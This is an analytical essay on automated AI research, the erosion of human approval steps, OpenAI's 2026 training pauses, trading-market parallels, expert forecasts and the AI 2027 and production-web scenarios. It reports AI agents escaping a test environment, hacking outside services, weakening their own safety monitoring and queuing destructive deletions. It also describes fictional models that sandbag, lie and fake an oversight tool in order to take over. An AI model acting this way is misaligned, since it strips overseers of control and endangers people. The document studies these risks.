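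By the summer of 2026, the approval prompts had become a formality for many people. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of them and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But when 1,053 professional testers did coding work in an experiment Anthropic paid for, and got a prompt for a clearly dangerous command partway through, only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after more than 50 prompts.

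"Auto mode", an automated check that reads each command and blocks the risky ones, stopped 89.0% of the same commands. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so keeping the human prompt as a second layer would have raised the share caught to only 89.6%.

There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run longer, and says that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that people tire of approving commands but wants more independent confirmation that auto mode is safe. He notes that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

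In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to asking a person for approval. Anthropic still advises people to manually check high-stakes changes to live systems.

Auto mode is also the default inside Anthropic, so people there presumably no longer approve most of the commands Claude runs when helping to build later models. In one internal case, Claude tried to shut down processes on a large computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips, but auto mode stopped it. Judging by the experiment, a person fifty prompts into the session might well have approved these actions.

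Users began removing approval prompts before Anthropic did. By June, 62% of users had at some point bypassed them or told the tool to stop asking about a type of command. Anthropic's explanation is that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel (Vorwerck, 2026, *Running auto mode in production*). The approval-delay example describes the same problem on a much larger scale.

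When Claude showed users a plan and asked whether to go ahead, they rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual commands. Some of these rejections must have been matters of taste, and the difference doesn't show that people would spot a dangerous plan. Still, people seem to think harder about a few large questions than about hundreds of small ones. A company that dropped the small approvals and kept the large ones might lose less control than the number of missing prompts suggests.

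### Code review

Code review is a larger approval step than a permission prompt, and so far AI has mostly supplemented human reviewers rather than replaced them. People at Anthropic presumably still review code alongside the automated reviewer, since the company calls human review a bottleneck.

Anthropic tested the automated reviewer on the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat website. If it had reviewed every change, it would have caught about a third of these bugs before they reached users. That is a worthwhile gain, because skilled engineers and any checks in place at the time had missed them.

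The test is much weaker evidence about whether the automated reviewer could replace people, because it included only bugs that people had missed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people catch 80 of every 100 bugs and the automated reviewer would catch a third of the other 20. With both reviewing, about 13 bugs get through. If people stop reviewing, the total also depends on how many of the other 80 bugs the automated reviewer catches, which the test didn't measure. If it catches 95% of them, about 17 bugs get through in total. If it catches only a third, about 67 do.

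Reviews can also become less thorough while remaining mandatory. Code per engineer at Anthropic rose to eight times its earlier level, and then to 45 times. If engineers still spent the same total time on review, code that once got an hour of attention would get seven and a half minutes after the first rise and 80 seconds after the second. Engineers may now spend much more of their day on review, which would make the drop smaller, but they could hardly spend 45 times as much.

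### OpenAI's pauses

Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI responded with the most extensive set of stops that any leading AI company has publicly described.

| 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| From 20 July | Shut down and then restricted a service used for training, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy |
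| 7 August | Added restrictions on Astra, an upcoming model, after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities |
| 18 August | Announced that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run under new safety and security requirements |
| Late September | Paused training of its latest models again, after agents acted beyond their instructions on government websites |
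| 28 September | Confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra |

The stops covered only part of the company's work. In the week after 7 August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in reinforcement learning fell by a further 59.2%. But OpenAI reports that the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power for reinforcement learning, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

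Researchers had found other uses for the chips, and what they learned on other models could still help Astra's successors. A restriction on one model therefore delays its successors much less than it delays that model. It also disrupts the company less than a complete halt would, so it is easier to impose.

Other changes were meant to last. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that look for things like unauthorised access and data theft during training and testing. If a monitor finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

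Unlike a permission prompt, this arrangement lets the agent continue without approval, but the agent should stop if people can't decide in time. It depends on monitors detecting the problem and staff following the rule. OpenAI estimates that monitoring also requires roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend and can block it from internal use. This may be the most important change for a successor chain, because a new model starts work on the next one during internal use. Many safety checks apply only when a model is about to be released to the public, and by then it may already have written much of its successor's code.

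The release decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, which came on top of these checks, is the clearest recent case of an approval step working as intended. OpenAI turned the model down even though it had planned to launch it in October and had strong rivals. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and tended to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

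OpenAI probably gave up less by rejecting GPT-6.1 than it would have by rejecting GPT-6, because the later model was an update. A company may also still use a model in its own research after withholding it from customers. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. The same managers could decide differently next time, which is why some proposed laws would give a government the power to block a release.

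### Whether competition is the cause

The permission prompts disappeared in a very competitive market, but competition may not be the reason, since programmers at a company with no rivals would also get tired of clicking "approve". OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar automated reviewer, which fits both explanations because OpenAI's customers have the same complaint. The companies also compete on how safe their automated review is. Anthropic's announcement included an outside test in which 5.83% of attacks using planted instructions succeeded against an OpenAI model with automated review, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode.

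The incidents at OpenAI are no better as evidence of competition. In the Hugging Face case, the agents crossed a boundary that the company wanted to keep. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reported that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet. The report suggests that a safeguard can disappear without any manager or customer deciding to remove it, a possibility that the models of competition leave out.

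OpenAI's pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that competition makes companies drop every check they can. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI announced its August restrictions days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. OpenAI went ahead with the restrictions even though both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause and extra safety work had delayed Astra by "a certain number of weeks".

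But all the pauses were by OpenAI, which had just had a very public failure. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests the Astra delay may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities. Lawmakers were also pressing the industry to slow down, so OpenAI may have had as much to lose from continuing as from pausing.

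The pauses were also short compared with the time needed to develop a model. A two-week stop adds about 8% to a six-month cycle. In the fifth generation of the approval-delay example, where the AI work takes 11 days, the same stop would more than double the total time. OpenAI has shown that it will accept a delay of a few weeks at today's pace, which is weak evidence about what it would do in a much faster race.

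Competition is easier to see in the reasons people give for not stopping. Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argued that a pause by one company would accomplish much less and would change who is in front. President Trump made a similar argument about countries. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes him as saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China and intended to stay ahead.

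Both statements concern a halt to development, which sacrifices much more than a code review or a safety test. So far, competition seems to deter long pauses more clearly than it removes routine approvals. Where people have dropped routine approvals, the reasons have mostly been boredom and the volume of work, and both will grow as agents do more.

### What happened in automated trading

The stock market replaced people with machines earlier, and the effect of competition is much easier to document there. In January 2005, human specialists still handled many orders at the New York Stock Exchange. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the exchange took an average of 10.1 seconds to execute a small order and had 79% of the trading in the shares it listed. Electronic rivals were much faster. By October 2009 the exchange had automated and cut the time to 0.7 seconds, but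 its share had fallen to 25%. Regulation also favored automation, because a rule adopted in 2005 protected only price quotes that a computer could fill immediately.

Brokers faced the same pressure. Checking each order takes time, so some brokers let their fastest customers send orders straight to an exchange in the broker's name without checking them first.

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, to about 9% below its previous close, then regained most of the sudden drop within half an hour. The official investigation focused on an automated programme that sold 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The programme was set to keep up with the volume of trading regardless of price, and it finished in about 20 minutes. A sale of that size by the same firm earlier that year, done partly by hand, had taken more than five hours. The futures price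 stopped falling after an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange halted trading for five seconds. Prosecutors later also blamed a trader who had placed fake orders, and researchers still disagree about the causes of the crash.

Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. A technician installing new software had missed one of eight servers, and no second person checked the installation. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that pointed to the error, but nobody acted on them. When trading began, obsolete code on the missed server sent out millions of orders while processing 212 from customers, and one attempted repair made the problem worse.

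A second person reviewing the installation might have prevented the whole loss, while the people who tried to help during those 45 minutes achieved very little. This is a reason for AI companies to require human approval before a training run or an internal deployment, instead of relying on people to intervene once agents are working at full speed.

After the flash crash, American exchanges began to halt trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. They later replaced this with moving price limits. Since 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 has halted trading in all shares for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020. The SEC also required brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. That rule was already in force when Knight failed, and the SEC fined the firm $12 million for breaking it.

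Regulators therefore never brought back human approval of each trade. They settled on automatic checks for every order and, when something looks badly wrong, a forced stop long enough for people to think. Auto mode and OpenAI's 30-minute rule work in much the same way.

The most important difference for competition is that a market-wide circuit breaker stops every trader at the same time, so nobody loses ground by obeying it, while OpenAI's pause stopped only OpenAI. A circuit breaker also responds to a price that everybody can see, whereas a training run can go wrong inside a company without producing any public number.

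Trading mistakes are also easier to undo. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades after the flash crash, but a flawed model's influence on its successors can't be reversed as easily, particularly if several generations pass before anyone finds the flaw.

AI companies can fit in human approval more easily than the exchanges can. Having people approve trades that take a fraction of a second would mean giving up fast trading. A large training run takes months, so there is still plenty of time for a person to decide whether it should start.

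## What researchers expect: interviews, workshops and forecasts

If AI development becomes much faster, people won't have months to decide about each large training run. Researchers disagree about how likely such a speedup is, and their views depend partly on where they work.

### Company and academic researchers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. They found seven of the 25 through papers on the subject, eight through conference workshops on topics such as self-improving models, and ten through recommendations and their own contacts, including some from an AI safety training programme. Eleven worked or had worked at a leading AI company, nine were at universities, and five were elsewhere. The interviewees had probably thought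 about the question much more than most AI researchers, so their answers don't show what the field as a whole believes.

Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. These findings are compatible, because someone can think explosive growth is unlikely and still rank it among the worst risks.

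Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through small improvements. Academics more often expected obstacles that would require new concepts. Company researchers said their leaders encouraged them to discuss the subject, while one doctoral student said academics who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

Each side can explain away the other's view. Company researchers said they had seen from the inside how earlier objections failed. Sceptics replied that companies have investors to impress, and some participants noted that believers tend to leave universities for companies. If so, the two groups would disagree even if working at a company taught people nothing. The four former company researchers offer a partial check, since they had inside experience but no longer worked for the companies, and their views were mixed.

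Field and colleagues had Claude sort the participants' positions for the charts, and nobody measured whether a second person would group the interview themes the same way. Small differences between the groups therefore mean little.

Compute came up as a possible bottleneck in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from coming up with ideas, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. The weak-to-strong experiments fit this view, since the agents had plenty of ideas but people struggled to design scoring the agents couldn't game.

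One professor expected that people would become the bottleneck once AI could run whole research cycles, and that companies would "try to remove the humans, by all means". The concern that commercial incentives work against safety came up in only three interviews, while the fear that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it came up in 17.

The participants also expected competition to affect which models companies release. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten thought companies would keep models capable of AI research to themselves, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on things like company culture. The paper's abstract gives a different figure for internal use, 17 of 25, without explaining the difference. The most common argument for secrecy was keeping an advantage over rivals, and the most common argument for release was the need for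 revenue and investment.

### Why the same facts led to different forecasts

The participants in the July 2025 workshop that Toner and colleagues described broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and worth preparing for. They also agreed that AI was already doing useful research work. But they disagreed widely about what would happen next, and often talked past each other because they had different pictures of automation in mind:

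- **Explosion:** AI does a growing share of the research, and faster progress soon removes each remaining bottleneck.
- **Fizzle:** AI does a growing share of the research, but the results improve AI too little to keep the gains compounding.
- **Amdahl's law:** AI never learns to do some necessary tasks, so people continue to set the pace.
- **Expanding pie:** Progress keeps creating new kinds of work that AI can't do yet. It may be very fast, but people remain central.

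In all four pictures, AI does a growing share of today's research tasks, so a rise in that share isn't evidence for one over the others. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had sped up. That is evidence against the view that automation would make no difference, but it doesn't show which picture is right, because progress could double in speed early on in any of them.

Other observations would be more useful. If researchers keep taking on new kinds of work as AI takes over the old kinds, that is evidence for the expanding pie. If AI does more and more of the research but training methods improve no faster, that is evidence for a fizzle. Toner and colleagues also suggest watching how quickly AI moves up a ladder of four abilities: engineering, running experiments, proposing ideas and setting strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two. Anthropic's later test of 129 research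 decisions begins to measure the ability to propose ideas, but there is still no test for setting strategy.

Even full automation of AI research might not quickly change the world outside AI companies. Some participants thought AI able to do AI research would be good at most other things too. Others expected it to need a lot of new data, or slow trial and error, in each new field. Measuring whether AI is learning new tasks from fewer examples would help settle this disagreement. A long delay between the automation of AI research and its effects outside AI companies would give governments time to respond.

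### Surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which some respondents read a two-step argument for an intelligence explosion. First, once AI does "nearly all research and development", better AI will speed up technology in general, "including further progress in AI". Second, "over a short period (less than 5 years)", this feedback loop could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster". They were then asked, "How likely do you find this argument to be broadly correct?"

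The median answer was 41–60%, as it had been in 2016 and 2022, but individual answers varied widely. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 survey, 29% of respondents found the argument likely, 21% gave it about even odds and 50% found it unlikely.

The question also sets a higher bar than a fast takeoff in AI, because it covers all technology. AI progress could become ten times as fast while medicine and construction sped up much less. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance of explosive technological progress was 20% within two years of machines outperforming people at every task, and 80% within 30 years.

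The survey's forecasts depended heavily on the framing of the question. Respondents asked when machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task gave a median of 17 years. Those asked for probabilities for fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years. The two questions were essentially the same, so a difference of a few years between two expert forecasts means very little.

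Later surveys have mostly asked about topics other than an intelligence explosion. A University College London team polled 4,260 AI researchers in summer 2024, and 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks (Tech Brew, 2025). *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A researcher could hold either opinion without expecting an intelligence explosion.

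The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys scientists, economists and people with strong forecasting records, has asked questions closer to this subject. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best AI score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader noted in a comment under the article that the test had only 15 problems, so this apparent five-year error reflects a difference of about three problems between the two forecasts.

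### The sceptical case

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that the intelligence explosion is still pure speculation sixty years after Good proposed it. In El Louadi's view, companies make progress in AI by using ever more money and hardware, and talk of superintelligence distracts from the power that a few companies already have. Readers can now check the factual claims behind this argument.

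| Claim in November 2025 | How it looks a year later |
|---|---|
| No AI has shown sustained, autonomous self-improvement | Still true of a chain without people, but Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, under supervision |
| People came up with every major new architecture | Apparently still true, though agents have invented training methods in experiments |
| Progress is smooth, with no sudden acceleration | Doubtful even then, since the best score on Epoch AI's index began to rise almost twice as fast around April 2024 |
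| Spending rises while yearly gains shrink | True of the one exam cited, on which the best models were already near the maximum score |
| Rates of catastrophic failure fall by orders of magnitude every year | El Louadi gives no figures, and OpenAI's models hacked five outside services in July 2026 |

The evidence for smooth progress has a more basic flaw. El Louadi's graph of "observed" progress plots how much models should have improved, calculated from the growth in training compute using a known scaling law, rather than actual test results. The line would look smooth even if AI had doubled the pace of software research.

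Rising research costs don't rule out an explosion, because the growth models already assume that ideas get harder to find. The sixty years without an explosion are weak evidence against one, because for nearly all of that time no AI could do much AI research.

Ege Erdil, whose start-up Mechanize makes data for training AI to automate software engineering, gave a more technical version of the case in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, published around the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. Erdil thought AI was "very far" from doing fairly simple software engineering on its own. Within about a year, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code, and OpenAI reported that its systems could do research tasks that take a skilled person days. Erdil also doubted that companies were holding back much better models, but METR's assessment of Anthropic included several unreleased models.

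Erdil's other argument has held up better, though nothing since has settled it. He said that automating research effort wouldn't by itself produce enormous progress, because compute would still be scarce. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, made a related argument in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). He said that people have used AI to help build AI for years, and that attempts to have it train new systems have brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. So the sceptics have been wrong mainly about how soon AI could do the work, and they may still be right about how much it would speed up progress.

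### Dated forecasts

Forecasts now put full automation much sooner than they used to. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. ABC News reports that OpenAI's next goal is an automated researcher by March 2028. Chan and 21 co-authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, write that some experts expect full automation within a few years. A Korean news report on their paper, *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (정, 2026), gives a more specific forecast for long projects.

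In November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the safety researcher Paul Christiano went further. Until a few months earlier, Patel had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer (Patel, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). Christiano's forecast appears in Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026).

| Source | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | September 2026 | An automated AI researcher by March 2028 (a company goal) |
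| Chan and colleagues | September 2026 | AI could do most AI research projects that now take months within two years |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months |

These forecasts are less independent than they look. Mowshowitz describes the November revisions as responses to METR's report on Anthropic, and Patel cites the same report. Several people changing their minds because of one report is much weaker evidence than several people reaching the same view separately, especially when outsiders can't see most of the evidence behind the report.

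### How much to trust the experts

Expert forecasts of AI abilities that can now be checked have usually predicted them too late. Transformer reports that respondents to the 2023 survey thought AI might be able to download and fine-tune an open language model by itself as soon as 2028. The agents in PostTrainBench were doing something very similar by early 2026. Company leaders have sometimes predicted abilities too early. In early 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could be writing all code within a year. More than a year later, Claude was writing just over 80% of Anthropic's code.

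This record is a reason to expect new abilities sooner than the median survey answer suggests. It is much weaker evidence about whether a chain of AI systems designing their successors will accelerate, because nobody has seen a fully automated one. Ramez Naam, who foresaw the boom in solar power and batteries, took the sceptical side in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), but being right about other technologies doesn't settle the matter either.

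Machine-learning researchers also aren't necessarily experts on this question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many had limited exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Expertise in training models helps someone judge which research tasks are hard to automate, but it doesn't make them an expert on diminishing returns or races between companies.

Financial interests make company forecasts harder to trust. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that METR's report appeared shortly before Anthropic was due to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company in that position gains if investors believe its AI is about to improve itself.

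But some insiders' statements go against their employers' obvious interests. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. They also asked the US government to support work on ways to deliberately control the pace of AI development. The claim about automation could help to sell shares, but the request could lead to limits on the companies' business. El Louadi would reply that large companies can use such warnings to shape regulation in their favour. That may explain some executives' warnings, but it is less convincing for more than a thousand employees, many of whom presumably own shares that would lose value if development slowed.

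## Scenarios and exercises that combine the chain with a race

Writing a scenario means working out what the first company to automate AI research would do next and how its rivals would respond, which a forecast of the date leaves out. It is therefore a way to check whether an accelerating chain and a race are compatible.

### The chain in *AI 2027*

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which automates its own research to stay ahead of its American rivals and of DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Vaguer claims are more likely to be true but give people less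 to debate.

| Date in the story | Newest system | Speed of algorithmic progress, relative to people without AI | DeepCent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times | About six months behind by mid-2026 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times | Steals Agent-2 in February |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 times | Adapting Agent-2 to its own chips |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 times | Two months behind, at 10 times |
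| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 times | Two months behind |

*AI 2027* attributes about half of past AI progress to algorithms and half to more compute, so Agent-3's fourfold speed-up of algorithmic progress only roughly doubles the overall pace. With Agent-4, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, which is a fast takeoff by any of the definitions based on years of progress. Agent-4 takes about three weeks to train, and from Agent-2 onwards new systems arrive two to six months apart, so the scenario doesn't require generation times to shrink towards zero.

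The 50-fold speed-up is harder to reconcile with the evidence on compute. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed, and AI 2027 says that a shortage of compute for experiments limits the gain to 50-fold. By Forethought's arithmetic for a fixed supply of compute, even that gain requires an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of at least 0.85, close to the top of the range found in other industries. AI 2027 explains the gain by saying that the systems choose better experiments. It estimates that any speed-up above about 25-fold requires AI that is better than the best people at deciding what to try and what to learn from it, which is the ability that experiments have tested least.

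### The vote on Agent-4

In September 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its aims differ from the ones they tried to give it. It does better on some safety research tasks when they add random noise to it, as if it had been holding back. Probes of its internal workings suggest it often thinks about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. The safety team wants to freeze Agent-4 and have the older Agent-3 design a more transparent replacement. Others at the company reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind.

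A whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the press, and the decision goes to a committee of company and government representatives. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 and one in which it votes 6–4 to slow down. Two changed votes would be enough to switch the ending. The scenario gives no evidence about which vote is more likely.

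Once algorithmic progress in AI 2027 is running at 50 times the old pace, a two-month pause would give up more than eight years' worth of progress and let DeepCent catch up. OpenBrain loses its lead in roughly this way in the slowdown ending. It brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies of Agent-4 and catch them telling contradictory lies. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which reasons in plain English so that people can follow it. Safer-1 speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4 by then, and DeepCent has caught up by December.

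The American government rebuilds the lead by shutting down the leading AI projects of five other companies and selling most of their compute to OpenBrain, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%. No company could make up for a pause this way without a government's help.

In the race ending of "AI 2027", Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests rather than to follow OpenBrain's rules. Agent-5 works out what evidence would make the oversight committee trust it and supplies that evidence, including a fake tool that reports its thoughts as harmless. In 2030, a later system kills almost everyone.

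### Where people stop deciding

People at OpenBrain lose control over the course of a year. The table covers the months before the vote and then the race ending.

| Date | What people stop doing | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Judging a finished model, since Agent-2's weights change every day | The training method |
| April 2027 | Checking most of the work themselves, since one day of Agent-3's work takes them several days to check | Speed |
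| June 2027 | Choosing most of the research | The systems know more than they do |
| September 2027 | Running the company's network security | Agent-4's skill at hacking and fear of Chinese spies |
| October 2027 | Holding back a model they have reason to distrust | The rival |
| November 2027 | Limiting what Agent-5 may do | The rival and Agent-5's advice |
| 2028 | Questioning Agent-5's recommendations, which they still formally approve | Agent-5's advice |
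| 2028 | Keeping people in control of new weapons | The rival and Agent-5's advice |

In the first three changes, people give up decisions because they can't keep up, much as real users grew tired of approving commands. Neither the rival nor AI advice directly causes these changes, though OpenBrain automates its research because it wants to win. By the time the committee meets, the system it is voting on already guards the company's network.

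AI advice matters little before October. When staff ask Agent-3 about the race, it gives a measured answer that happens to suit them, saying that current methods seem to be working so far. Agent-5 is far more influential. It can leave the committee in place and just make sure that it keeps approving what Agent-5 wants. Finally, Agent-5 tells American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, while China's AI systems give Chinese leaders the same warning about America. The advice on each side worsens the rivalry, which in turn makes the advice more persuasive.

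The AI advisers in the slowdown ending behave differently. In February 2028, the President asks Safer-3 how to proceed. It sets out several strategies, including a compromise with China that would leave more time for caution, but the President chooses to race. Honest advice doesn't help much if the person receiving it prefers to take the risk. By April, AI systems have also written most of the tests and the safety argument for Safer-4, their superintelligent successor, so the people who approve it have little independent evidence.

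### How the scenario has fared

Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 was their most likely year for human-level AI when they published the scenario. The dates by which they gave it a 50% chance were somewhat later.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the project raised its estimate of the pace to 70–90% and began to count the time needed to train each new model, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecast.

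Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) then revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* because of METR's report on Anthropic. They calculate that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate, five months ahead of the scenario on this one measure. All of them now think that AI able to replace a leading company's entire research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

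Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched the speed-up, the median date for replacing the research staff became February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates as late as mid-2028. They reached no firm conclusion about why the model had been wrong. A surprise of that size is a good reason to change a forecast, but also a reason to doubt the new dates, which depend heavily on METR's redacted report.

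The forecasts also assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so their dates don't account for any decision to slow down.

The scenario has been less accurate about the race than about the technology. In the story, OpenBrain's American rivals start out three to nine months behind, but the AI Futures Project put the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. The Project also considers the scenario's chapter on China inaccurate, because the Chinese government doesn't seem to have merged the country's AI companies into one project. The best Chinese models were about seven months behind, though, close to the six months in the story.

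A closer race leaves less time for caution. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variant about such a race, OpenBrain has two American competitors only one month behind. The company could investigate a suspicious model for about four weeks before losing its lead, instead of about two months. But OpenAI paused some of its training in July 2026 when its rivals were about that close, though it had much clearer evidence, from its models' hacking, than the committee in the story has.

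### The production web

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people lose control to an AI system that sets out to take it. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), an essay by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, describes how people could lose control without any single system trying to take over.

The scenario begins with software that recommends more profitable business decisions. Managers find they can let it run their staff directly, and companies that keep people in charge start to fall behind. The most automated companies make deals faster than people can follow, and they increasingly trade with one another. Critch calls the resulting network a "production web". One of the companies then develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software, and machines replace most of the remaining workers within a few years.

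The companies pursue a mixture of profit, size and market share that their software learned by imitating business leaders. Goods become very cheap, so harm is hard to prove in court. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely keep them content. By the time people are sure something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to stop them, and the companies gradually use up resources that people need to survive.

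Nobody in this story discovers a suspicious model that they could freeze, so there is no vote like the one on Agent-4. Each manager who hands over a decision is right that the company would lose business by keeping it. Shutting down one company's software would only send its customers to competitors. The chain also matters less than in *AI 2027*. Software that improves itself speeds up the handover, but companies could lose control this way over many years, without a fast takeoff.

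The weak point is that owners and board members want to survive too. If the software did what they asked, they could have it warn them early and help them press for common rules. The story therefore works only if the software has subtly wrong aims or people can't agree on rules in time. Stock exchanges and regulators agreed on automatic trading halts after the flash crash, but everyone had seen prices collapse within minutes, while a production web would give people cheap goods for years before the damage was obvious. Critch also gave no dates or growth rates, so nobody can grade this story as the AI Futures Project graded its own.

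### What the same authors would change

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a scenario in which things go well. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, until 2040. They agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and check each other's compliance, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

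In the story, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The two countries also deliberately enter "mutually assured compute destruction", deterrence based on threats to computing hardware. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the aim as slowing superintelligence until the world is ready, since the authors don't think people can prevent it altogether. Life still changes very quickly, and only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by the mid-2030s.

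The plan differs from *AI 2027* mainly in how much a company loses by waiting. A company that stops to investigate a model loses little if its rivals have to stay within the same limits and it has no secret lead to protect. But the plan starts with the agreement that diplomats fail to reach in both endings of *AI 2027*, when DeepCent is close behind or level.

### Tabletop exercises

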